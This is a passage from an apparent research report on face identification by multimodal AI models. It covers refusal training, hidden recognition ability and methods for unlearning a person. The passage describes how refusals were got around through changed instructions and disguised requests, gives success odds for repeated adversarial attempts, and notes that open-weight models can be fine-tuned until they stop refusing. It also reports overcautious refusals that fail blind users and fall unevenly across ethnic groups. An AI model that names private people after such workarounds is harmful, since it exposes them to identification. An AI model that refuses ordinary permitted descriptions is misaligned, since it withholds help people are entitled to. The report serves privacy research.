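The method is therefore promising for companies that want to search images without recognizing people. It is less useful against someone who has a copy of the encoder, because the projection is a separate step they can skip. The matching tests compare photographs only with other photographs, so they don't show whether CLIP could still link a face to a written name after the projection.

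### From comparing pairs to searching a gallery

Speed is another obstacle to using a multimodal model for gallery searches. A dedicated system only has to compare templates, while a multimodal model has to answer questions about the photographs. In the study by Öztürk and colleagues, each comparison took roughly 400 questions, and 10,000 comparisons took about 20 days per model on an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. At that rate of nearly three minutes per comparison, a search of a million people would take more than five years. With only one photograph per person, each comparison would need one question, but the search would still take about five days.

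The table compares three ways of identifying someone on properties that matter for a face database.

| Property | Dedicated recognizer with a gallery | Multimodal model comparing supplied photographs | Memorized identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 12 million people in Grother's example | Practical only for small galleries | Unknown; about 2,600 celebrities extracted from one CLIP model |
| Adding a person | One photograph can be enough | One photograph can be enough | Further training |
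| Deleting a person | Delete the template | Delete the photograph | Change the model's weights |
| Rejecting strangers | Possible at very strict thresholds | Poor in the open models tested | Possible with a threshold in CLIP; uncertain when a model answers in words |

A multimodal model given a folder of labeled photographs works like a small face database. It may be good enough for a user who wants to know which of ten colleagues appears in a picture. For larger galleries, a dedicated recognizer is faster and more accurate.

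Dedicated recognizers also perform poorly on badly degraded photographs, and they can identify only people whose photographs are in the gallery. A gallery collected from the web, like Clearview AI's, can include people who never dealt with the company.

### An assistant with a face database

A company can also combine the two technologies, using a dedicated recognizer to find a person's name and a language model to answer questions about them. Meta worked on this for its Ray-Ban smart glasses. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes the plan, which became public in February when *The New York Times* uncovered an internal memo. Wearers would be able to identify people in view and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. Engineers reportedly considered one version limited to people already connected to the wearer on Meta's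 platforms, and another without that limit.

On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put large parts of this system, internally called NameTag, into the app that accompanies the glasses. More than 50 million devices had downloaded the app, though users could not turn the feature on. Meta removed the code the next day, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had made no final decision about the feature.

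The digital rights group EFF examined the app and confirmed that it contained the code. NameTag would turn each face in view into a faceprint, a template of 2,048 numbers, and compare it with the faceprints in the user's database. At four bytes per number, the faceprints of 1,000 people would take up about eight megabytes, which any phone can store.

According to EFF, another researcher connected a phone to a computer in debug mode and added a face to the database with a few commands. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view. This shows that the main parts worked together, but a trial with one face doesn't measure how often the system would misidentify strangers.

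Meta had also explored a much larger gallery. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that Meta's license for Rank One's face recognition software allows up to 10 million templates. The license doesn't show that Meta enrolled anyone.

A product like this does not need a language model that has memorized identities. Suppose a wearer meets a neighbor who has only one photograph online and whom no language model can recognize. If the neighbor's faceprint and name are in the database, the recognizer finds the match and the app can pass the name to the assistant as text. The assistant can then look up the neighbor's profile without processing the face. Deleting the faceprint would prevent the match, but removing the neighbor from the language model's weights would have no effect.

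## Refusal training and the abilities that remain behind it

Developers can train a model to decline requests to name people in photographs. This refusal training makes tests harder to interpret, because a model that declines to name Ruth Adler may or may not have learned her face.

### How a refusal becomes the likeliest answer

A large multimodal model assigns a probability to every possible answer and usually gives one of the most probable. For refusal training, the developer collects photographs with questions about who is pictured, pairs each question with a refusal, and adjusts the weights to make these refusals more likely. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Suppression*, describe the general form of such training. In simplified notation, it minimizes

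L = L_retain + λ · L_refuse, where L_refuse = −E [ log p(refusal | image, question) ]

Here E is the average over the sensitive examples, L_retain is the ordinary training loss on harmless questions, and λ sets the balance between the refusal term and L_retain. The formula rewards the model for refusing and for staying useful, but it does not require the model to forget a name. The name becomes a less likely answer only because the refusal becomes more likely and the probabilities of all answers must add up to 100%.

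Suppose a model can respond to a photograph of Adler with her name, Paul Meyer's name or a refusal. It gives these answers scores of 5, 2 and 1, and converts the scores to probabilities in the same way as CLIP. Refusal training then adds 9 to the refusal's score and leaves the other two unchanged. The last column shows a model that never learned Adler's face and gives both names a score of 2.

| Answer | Before refusal training | After refusal training | Adler never learned, after refusal training |
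|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruth Adler" | 93.6% | 0.67% | 0.03% |
| "Paul Meyer" | 4.7% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| A refusal | 1.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

After refusal training, both models almost always refuse, so a user can't tell them apart. But the model that learned Adler's face still assigns her name about 20 times (e³) the probability of Meyer's, as it did before. Real training also shifts the other scores somewhat, so the ratio would not stay exactly the same.

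### Gone, unspoken or never learned

When a model refuses to name someone, it may still be able to link the face to the name, it may have lost that ability, or it may never have had it. To find out which, a researcher has to get the model to answer anyway or measure the probabilities it assigns to names.

If the model then names Adler correctly in new photographs and doesn't give her name to other people, it already had the link. If it does no better with her than with a stranger, it probably has no usable link, though the test may have been too weak to reveal it. The result would be the same whether the model had forgotten Adler or never learned her. Only a comparison with an earlier version of the model can distinguish these cases. If the earlier version named her and the later one can't, training has removed the link.

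*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, includes a test of this kind. GPT-5 had declined to answer 260 questions with their pictures removed. When allowed to guess, it answered 250 of them and got 25.0% right, compared with about 20% for random guessing. GPT-5 therefore lacked the knowledge to answer nearly all of these questions. The same test would work even better for names, since a random guess at a stranger's name is almost never right.

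Some models are bad at naming faces even when they don't refuse. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) asked the open model InternVL3.5 14B to name some of the world's most famous people, using four pictures of each. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time and Cristiano Ronaldo once. It never named Lionel Messi and twice mistook him for Ronaldo. Most of its errors were wrong names, so refusal training is an unlikely explanation. The model had apparently learned few of these faces well enough to name them.

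### An accuracy of zero

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes safety tests of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could process images, released in September 2023. OpenAI tested whether the model would identify people in photographs. It used public datasets for celebrities and members of Congress, and photographs of its own employees for people it called semi-private or private. The model refused more than 98% of these requests, and OpenAI reported that it could reduce the model's accuracy to 0%. The model also refused requests to match faces.

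OpenAI's accuracy tests gave the model five options to choose from. A model that could recognize none of the faces but always answered would have been right about 20% of the time, so a score of 0% is a sign of refusal. A model that refused 98% of the questions would score 0.4% if it chose at random on the rest and 2% if it could recognize every face. A score close to zero is therefore compatible with almost any level of recognition ability.

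Other evidence shows that GPT-4 had learned some faces. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal told *The New York Times* in July 2023 that the technology could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* adds that GPT-4 could recognize OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. So when GPT-4V came out two months later, it had learned prominent people's faces but refused to name them, while it may never have learned the faces of most of the employees. The refusal rate can't show this difference, because the model was trained to refuse in both cases.

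### The same photographs under different instructions

In an informal comparison in July 2025, which included the profile photo discussed earlier, Woolf also tested six models on pictures of famous people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL all named Barack Obama, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. For a picture of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, Gemini and Qwen gave both names in the right order. Llama swapped them, and Mistral mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive who doesn't look like her. GPT-4.1 and Claude again gave no names.

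Woolf then changed the instructions, and both models named Obama, Zuckerberg and Chan. They also named all four lead actors on a new film poster, although Claude swapped two of them. The weights hadn't changed, so the models must already have been able to name these people. Neither model named Woolf under the new instructions. GPT-4.1 had previously replied that it couldn't identify the person, but now replied that it didn't know. This is consistent with it having learned Obama's face but not Woolf's.

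The comparison covers only four images and one author. The pictures of Obama and Zuckerberg may have been in the training data with their captions, and the poster showed a film whose cast had been public for a year, so the models could have worked out the actors from the title. Still, a few correct names show that a refusal can hide knowledge. Webster and Furon found the same on a larger scale. GPT-4o refused their plain requests to name celebrities but named about half of them when the requests were disguised.

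The wording of a refusal also doesn't reliably show why a model refused. Mistral had just named Obama, but it responded to Woolf's photo that it couldn't identify people in images. It probably gave this stock refusal because it didn't recognize Woolf.

### What developers allow now

Anthropic has the clearest rule. Its current *Vision* documentation states that Claude "cannot be used" to name people in pictures and will decline if asked. "Cannot" could mean that Claude is unable to identify people or only that it isn't allowed to, and Claude's own explanations don't settle the question. In *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a 2026 test with a handful of photos, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly declined to name public figures, sometimes citing policy and sometimes inability.

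OpenAI's position has become harder to determine. In April 2025, it was still training models to refuse to identify people. OpenAI (2025) reports perfect scores on ordinary identification requests for both o3 and o4-mini, in the system card for these reasoning models. On adversarial requests, which try to get around the refusal, o3 scored 0.95 and o4-mini 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the older o1.

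Later documents are less specific about naming people in photographs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, has no specific rule on this in its privacy section. The section's general rule is that models should not provide private or sensitive information about people, but for public figures they may provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. A model may give out a mayor's office number, for example, but not a personal one. Under this rule, naming a senator in a photograph would seem to be acceptable.

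OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations of the feature but doesn't include naming people. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with disallowed combinations of text and images but doesn't mention person identification. Outsiders no longer have a published figure like the 98% for GPT-4V, though neither omission shows that OpenAI has dropped the refusals.

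A late 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* also prohibits customers from using the company's services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or for real-time biometric identification in public spaces. These rules cover what a customer uses the services for, and they apply whether or not the model would refuse.

Google's models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, have given names more readily. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers obscured Leonardo DiCaprio in a picture and asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in it. It confidently named two other famous men, and it gave different names when they repeated the question. A model that names celebrities may therefore also name people whose faces it can't make out.

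The evidence for Meta and xAI is older or less direct. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, named Obama in Woolf's test. xAI's Grok produced an invented face when users asked it to unmask an immigration agent, which shows little caution about identifying people but doesn't test whether Grok names them. Neither case shows how the companies' current models respond when asked directly who is in a photograph.

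### High refusal rates and correct answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPriv*, measured refusal and ability separately on a larger scale. They invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description for each, covering details such as names, faces, addresses and travel. They asked models to link these details, for example by deciding whether two images belonged to the same person or by tracing a face to a location and then to an identity. They counted a refusal as a failure. The table shows the scores for four models.

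| Model | Refused | Score on all questions | Score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GPT-5 scored about half as high as Qwen3-VL on all questions, but slightly higher on the questions it answered. Its score on all questions, 0.46, counts refusals as failures, so it is the lowest possible estimate of GPT-5's ability. Its score on the questions it answered, 0.91, may be too high an estimate, because the questions it refused could have been harder. Without refusals, it would score 0.91 overall only if it did as well on those questions as on the others.

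Refusal rates also varied with reasoning effort and the language of the question, neither of which changes what a model has learned. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how long it works on a question before answering. GPT-5 refused about 30% of the questions at low effort, 50% at medium and 68% at high, and its overall score fell from 0.50 to 0.46 and then to 0.10. Refusals explain only part of the final drop, since at high effort GPT-5 correctly answered only about a third of the questions it didn't refuse. At medium effort, it refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, refused 28% of the Chinese questions and 8% of the English ones.

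The people in *MultiPriv* are synthetic, so no model could have learned their names in training, and the evidence needed to link a name to a face was supplied with the question. *MultiPriv* therefore shows that refusals can hide the ability to connect such evidence, but it doesn't test memorized identities. The direct evidence on recall of real people still comes from the tests by Woolf and by Webster and Furon.

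Models may also refuse one kind of task but not another. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), GPT and Gemini models consistently declined to judge from a photograph whether someone was gay or straight, and each refused more than 90% of requests to compare two people's sexual orientation. Yet they edited photographs to make people look gay or straight, and Gemini refused at most about one such request in 900. Training the models to refuse one kind of question had left them able to use the underlying stereotype in another task. A stereotype about a group is different from knowledge of one person's face, but a model trained to decline direct questions about identity could similarly still use its knowledge of a face in other tasks.

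### What changes inside the model

Cao and colleagues looked for the information inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. They made 5,000 pictures that combined a face with invented written personal details, such as a name, address and phone number. They then trained the models to respond as if the private text were not there. The leakage rate is the share of private details in the test pictures that a model revealed.

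| Model | Before training | After training | After training, altered test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.7% | 0% | 94.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 79.4% | 0% | 80.0% |

The protection looked perfect in an ordinary test, but nearly all of it disappeared when Cao and colleagues changed the conditions under which the models produced their answers. Three other methods of teaching models to give safe answers also failed under these conditions, with leakage rates between 54% and 97%. Cao and colleagues call this "illusory protection".

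To find the cause, the researchers compared the vectors that represent the picture in each layer of the language model before and after training. By four measures of similarity, these vectors had barely changed except in the last few layers. This would not matter if the models extracted the private text only in those layers, so the researchers tested where they extract it. They gave a model a picture with private text and, at a chosen layer, replaced its image vectors with those from a copy of the picture without the text. If a private detail still appeared in the answer, the model must have extracted it before that layer.

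In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, training began to change the image vectors substantially at around layer 30 of 36. With the replacement at that layer, the model still gave about 60% of the private details, so it had extracted most of them in layers that training had hardly affected.

Cao and colleagues also propose a method that acts on the image vectors themselves. If f_p is the vector for a picture with private text and f_m the vector for the copy without it, their training adds the penalty

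λ · ‖ (I − P)(f_p − f_m) ‖

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a weight adjusted during training. P projects onto directions estimated from harmless pictures with random noise added, so the penalty doesn't apply to these directions and trains the model to ignore the rest of the difference. Under the altered conditions, leakage was at most 0.04% on the researchers' own test pictures. On a separate collection of private images, it was 6.5% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and 8.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, far below the original rates.

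This evidence applies to faces only by analogy, because a model must read a phone number from the picture to reveal it, whereas a memorized name comes from the model's weights. Still, there is some reason to expect a similar result. Cohen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 had passed on the identity of a pictured celebrity by about layer 20. If refusal training for faces also changes mainly the last few layers, it would leave that step intact. Researchers could check this by repeating the measurements by Cao and colleagues on a model before and after refusal training on questions about celebrities.

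### What refusals cost blind users

Blind people have good reasons to ask who or what is in a photograph. From March 2023, OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an organization that makes tools for visually impaired people, on an app that describes pictures from a user's phone. By September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI's GPT-4V system card reports that testers repeatedly asked to learn about the faces and visible features of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves, which is information sighted people get by looking around a room or in a mirror.

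Jonathan Mosen, a tester, had used the model to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reports that he was disappointed when the app stopped giving information about people's faces. The change went well beyond withholding names. The Decoder describes it as a block on descriptions of people, with the faces in the pictures blurred.

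OpenAI said it was working on ways for the app to describe people's features without naming them, and hoped one day to let blind users identify people too. It left open whether models should name public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind users should get special consideration. Allowing celebrities' names would help a blind person follow the news, but not recognize a cousin in a family photo. The user could supply labeled pictures of relatives for comparison, but GPT-4V was trained to refuse face matching too.

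Models can also be more overcautious about some groups than others. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models failed to answer questions about pictured people. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused in at most 2.2% of cases for any group, so high refusal rates are avoidable. A blind user who relied on Phi-3.5-Vision would often get no description of a pictured person, and this would happen more often for some groups than others.

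### Hosted services and downloadable weights

Despite these drawbacks, refusal training has advantages for privacy. The developer doesn't need to know which people a model has learned to recognize, so the same training can cover a senator, a small-town mayor and someone whose pictures nobody knew were in the data. It also protects people the model can't recognize, since a model that declines to name anyone can't misidentify them.

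Refusals also make misuse slower and less reliable. If OpenAI's scores on adversarial requests show the share that the models handled safely, about 23% of these requests got past o1 and 5% got past o3. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would have about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once with o1 and a 23% chance with o3. This would deter a curious user more than a determined one, who can keep trying. A user who got a name would also have to work out whether it was correct.

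A company that hosts a model on its own computers can add other protections. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that check prompts, uploaded files and the model's output. A company can also suspend the accounts of users who keep trying to identify people, and train the next version of the model on the attempts that succeeded. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes the model's own resistance as one of several layers of protection, with separate classifiers behind it.

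None of these safeguards works for a model whose weights anyone can download. A user who runs it privately can leave out the filters, make unlimited attempts unmonitored, and train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall existing copies. If such a model has learned Ruth Adler's face, refusal training protects her only from users who don't try hard to get around it.

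## How methods for unlearning a person work

Refusal training can leave the link between Ruth Adler's face and her name in a model's weights. Identity-level unlearning aims to remove that link. The developer changes the trained model to remove what it learned about one person while keeping the rest.

### What successful unlearning means

Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset that includes Adler. The forget set is the part about her, and the retain set is the part the model should keep. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone would produce a model that never learned her. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal of unlearning as making the original model behave like this retrained one:

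p_unlearned(y | x) ≈ p_retrained(y | x)

for every input x and answer y. The unlearned model should treat Adler as a stranger and be otherwise unchanged. Given her photograph, it may reply that it doesn't know her or guess wrongly, whichever the retrained model would do. It should still describe her hair and coat, and still recognize other politicians. Low accuracy on questions about Adler is therefore not enough, because a model that outputs gibberish also has low accuracy.

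The goal depends on what the forget set contains. If it contains only Adler's photographs, the retrained model could still learn from news articles that she is a politician. *MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) aims for this result, in which the model does not recognize her face but still answers written questions about her. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) counts the remaining text knowledge as a failure. Removing the link to her face is enough to stop a model from identifying Adler in the street, but it does not remove everything the model has learned about her.

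Retraining is the reference standard because the new model never processes the forget set, but it is rarely practical. The Qwen Team trained the joined parts of Qwen3-VL on about a trillion tokens, and a developer would have to repeat training on that scale for every batch of removal requests. People who adapt an open model usually don't have its original training data. Even the original developer would have to find every picture of Adler, including any captioned with an earlier name. Most methods therefore adjust the existing weights, using a sample of pictures and questions about the person.

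### Invented people as a test bed

Researchers often test these methods on MLLMU-Bench, which Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*. The benchmark has profiles of 500 fictitious people and 153 celebrities, with more than 14 questions per profile, some with a portrait and others only with text. Researchers give a model a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on all the fictitious profiles, then try to make it forget 5%, 10% or 15% of these people. The fictitious people appear nowhere else, so researchers can produce the reference model with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without the people to be forgotten.

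The picture questions typically ask for facts about the person, such as where they live, rather than their name. To answer correctly, the model must still connect the face with what it learned about that person.

One weakness of the benchmark is that models often learn its profiles poorly. In the tests by Huo and colleagues, before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered only 45.8% of the picture questions about the people to be forgotten. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so there was little knowledge to remove. The benchmark also has only one original portrait per person, and Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIM* that its altered test portraits often don't look like the same person. They also used a newer benchmark, ReMem, which has several pictures of each person. LLaVA-1.5 gave the right keyword for 93.3% of ReMem's questions before unlearning.

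### Running the training backwards

Ordinary training raises the probability p(y | x) of the right answer y to a question x. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set by minimizing

L_GA = E_f [ log p(y | x) ]

where E_f is the average over the forget set. This quantity has no lower limit. When the probability of "Ruth Adler" falls from 90% to 1%, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −4.6. At one in a million it is −13.8, and further training still pushes it down. The weights also serve other purposes, so the model soon produces gibberish on other subjects too. Zhang and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse".

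Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA − E_r [ log p(y | x) ]

where E_r is the average over the retain set. The added term protects other knowledge, but the forgetting term still has no lower limit. A variant, KL minimization, instead penalizes the model when its answer probabilities on the retain set depart from those of the original model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes the forgetting term itself:

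L_NPO = (2/β) E_f [ log( 1 + ( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )^β ) ]

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the answer, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has the weight

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1. It falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable, so training does little more to suppress an answer the model has mostly forgotten. With β close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and the method is nearly the same as gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's weights drift from their original values in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under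 NPO.

The tests of these methods used a text-only model that had learned about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with the retain loss passed a statistical comparison with a retrained model while largely preserving other abilities. Passing means that the test found no clear difference between the two models' outputs, which does not show that the models behave identically.

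A developer can also use the refusal loss from the previous section to train the model to give a fixed reply, such as "I don't know", on the forget set, but this may leave the name in the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. With NPO and the retain loss, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, which is closer to what a retrained model would do.

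### Changing only some of the weights

Other methods try to limit the damage by choosing which weights to change. MANU, the pruning method of Liu and colleagues, removes individual neurons, the small computing units in a network's layers. It calculates an importance I for each neuron n on the forget set and on the retain set, and combines them into a score:

score(n) = I(forget set, n) / ( I(retain set, n) + ε )

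where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. MANU then sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

The importance I is the sum of four measures of a neuron's activity. Three of them compare its activity on questions with a picture and questions without one. For average activity Z, the measure is

|Z_picture − Z_text| / ( Z_picture + Z_text + ε )

This measure is a questionable way to find a link between a face and a name, because a neuron that responds equally strongly to Adler's photograph and to her written name scores zero, although it could be an important part of the link.

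The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over questions with and without pictures, when the forget set contained 10% of the fictitious people.

| Neurons removed | Forgotten people | Retained people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Removing 2% of the neurons was fairly selective. With 10% removed, the model did no better on the people it should have remembered than on those it should have forgotten.

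MMUnlearner, the method of Huo and colleagues, uses gradient difference but applies the forgetting term only to selected weights. For each weight, it computes the squared gradient of the loss on two sets of questions. Set T contains picture questions about the person to be forgotten. Set P contains written questions about that person and questions about everyone else. A large squared gradient means that a small change in the weight strongly affects the answers. The forgetting term can change a weight only if

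(gradient on T)² / (gradient on P)² ≥ 1

so it leaves alone any weight that matters more for the knowledge to be kept.

On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered accuracy on picture questions about forgotten people from 45.8% to 31.2%, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best of four older methods lowered it only to 40.0%. Accuracy on picture questions about retained people barely changed, from 45.2% to 44.2%. Accuracy on written questions about the forgotten people fell from 38.4% to 34.2%, so the model kept most of that knowledge, as intended. In one example, the model called a pictured architect a marine biologist but still gave the right birth year when asked about her by name.

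### Where a model stores an identity

A better way to choose the weights would be to find where the model stores the information. *Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in a version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on the fictitious people. Each layer of its language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between the vectors for different words and parts of the picture. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms each vector separately.

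They began with causal tracing, which shows where information about a person affects the answer. Suppose the model receives a photograph of Adler and the question "Where does this person live?" The researchers record S, the log-probability of the correct answer. They replace the photograph with one of another person, which lowers S. They then repeat this run with the wrong photograph, but copy in the output that one part of the model produced for Adler's photograph. The effect of that part is

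effect = S_restored − S_wrong photo

A large effect means that the copied output carries information that identifies Adler. For photographs, the MLPs had their largest effects at the image vectors in layers 7 to 12 of 32, and for written names, in layers 0 to 5. The language model receives a name as text from the start, but it apparently has to combine information from many parts of a picture before it can use a face. Attention mattered most in later layers, at the last position before the answer. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 has passed on a pictured celebrity's identity by about layer 20.

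Information can pass through a layer that doesn't store it, so Ko and colleagues also transplanted weights. They took the model from before it learned the fictitious people and replaced some of its weights with those from the fine-tuned version. If the replaced weights store the facts, the model should become better at giving them. Transplanting only the MLP weights produced about 79% of the improvement from transplanting both MLP and attention weights, and transplanting only the attention weights produced 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap. The largest gains came from layers 8 to 15, close to the layers identified by causal tracing.

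These percentages compare two parts of the language model, so they don't measure how much recognizing a face depends on the image encoder.

The remaining question was which weights a developer can change without harming the model's ability to describe pictures. Ko and colleagues asked two kinds of questions about each photograph: some required knowledge of the person, such as where they live, and others only required looking at the picture, such as their hair color. For each kind, they estimated the importance of weight j as

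F_j = E [ (∂S / ∂θ_j)² ]

where θ_j is the weight and the average is over the questions. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of importance values in each part of the model. A high value means that both abilities depend on the same weights. The overlap was highest in the image encoder and the connecting network, lower in the attention weights, and lowest in the language model's MLPs.

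### Editing the layers that hold the facts

PAVA, the method that Ko and colleagues built on these results, changes only the MLPs with the largest effects in causal tracing, in a quarter of the language model's layers. It minimizes

L = L_NPO + λ · L_anchor

PAVA's first term lowers the probability of correct answers about the forgotten person. The second trains the edited model to keep giving the original model's answers to questions about visible details in the same photographs, such as clothing and background. The developer therefore needs no retain set, which may be unavailable after release and could itself contain personal data.

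The table shows the share of correct answers to picture questions after each method removed 5% of the fictitious people. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

| Method | Uses a retain set | Qwen2.5-VL, forgotten | Qwen2.5-VL, retained | LLaVA-1.5, forgotten | LLaVA-1.5, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 84.0% | 83.4% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 54.0% | 87.9% | 44.0% | 66.5% |
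| KL minimization | Yes | 72.0% | 83.7% | 52.0% | 67.6% |
| MANU | Yes | 46.0% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent | No | 40.0% | 61.2% | 36.0% | 51.8% |
| NPO | No | 60.0% | 73.5% | 54.0% | 61.2% |
| PAVA | No | 36.0% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 63.5% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, PAVA removed the most knowledge of the forgotten people and preserved far more knowledge of the others than MANU, whose score for retained knowledge fell to 45.7%. But on LLaVA-1.5, plain gradient difference did slightly better than PAVA on both.

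The choice of layers mattered when Ko and colleagues applied NPO without the anchor to Qwen2.5-VL. Changing the MLPs picked out by causal tracing reduced accuracy to 50% on forgotten people and 76.8% on retained people. Changing the same number of randomly chosen MLPs reduced both to 0.7%, so the model had stopped working. Changing attention layers left 74% of the answers about forgotten people correct.

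PAVA did less well in harder tests. When it had to remove 10% of the people from Qwen2.5-VL, correct answers about them fell only from 89% to 73%. When it had to remove 5% from Qwen3-VL, correct answers about them fell from 80% to 62%, and correct answers about retained people fell from 82.7% to 75.1%. In the same Qwen3-VL test, gradient difference also reduced correct answers about removed people to 62%, but correct answers about retained people were at 84.2%.

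It is also unclear how close PAVA's best result of 36% comes to successful unlearning. The judge accepted any answer that got at least one fact right, such as the person's country, which a model might guess from their appearance. A model that never learned these people would therefore score above zero, but the comparison doesn't include such a model. The scores for forgotten people all change in steps of two points, which suggests the test had only about 50 questions. If so, PAVA's four-point lead over gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-VL is a difference of two answers.

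### Changing the image encoder instead

AIM, by Lee and colleagues, comes from the same team at the Korean university KAIST as PAVA but changes only the image encoder. It works in two stages. In the first, the weights stay fixed, and the method learns a pattern T of small changes to pixels. Adding T to any photograph in the forget set should make the model reply that it doesn't know the person. In the second, AIM changes the encoder so that the original photographs produce the vectors that the altered ones produced before. It minimizes

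E ‖ E_θ(V) − E_θ₀(V + T) ‖²

where V is a photograph, E_θ is the encoder being changed and E_θ₀ is the original encoder.

To protect other people, AIM divides the change in each weight by an estimate of that weight's importance for them. The developer computes the importance for everyone once, right after the original training, and later subtracts the part that belongs to the forgotten person. The removal then requires no photographs of other people, but nobody can apply AIM to an existing model without these precomputed values.

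When 5% of the ReMem data was to be forgotten, AIM lowered the share of correct answers about forgotten people from 93.3% to 30.0%. On new pictures and rephrased questions, the share fell from 92.9% to 45.2%, so the model had forgotten more than the exact training photographs. For retained people, it also fell, from 100% to 76.7%. MANU did better, with 20.0% for forgotten people, 23.8% on the new pictures and questions, and 96.9% for retained people, but it used a retain set.

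After unlearning with AIM, the model often gave fluent answers about somebody else. When asked about the job of Kenji Tanaka, a fictitious man, it replied that Akira Kimura was a cafe server. This can count as successful unlearning, because a retrained model might make the same kind of mistake. But if the people were real, unlearning would have replaced a correct identification with a false one.

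PAVA and AIM seem to conflict on whether unlearning should change the image encoder. Ko and colleagues found that knowledge of people and visual skills overlap heavily there, which suggests leaving the encoder alone. But after AIM changed it, 82.7% of the answers about visible details in the forgotten people's photographs kept the same meaning, compared with 33.3% for MMUnlearner.

The two findings are compatible because recognizing Adler takes three steps, one each in the encoder, the connecting network and the language model. A developer can stop the model from recognizing her by breaking any one of them, even one that stores no facts about her. Huo and colleagues tested this by applying MMUnlearner to different parts of LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on picture questions about forgotten people fell from 45.8% to 30.4% when they changed only the language model and connecting network, and to 33.6%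 when they changed only the encoder.

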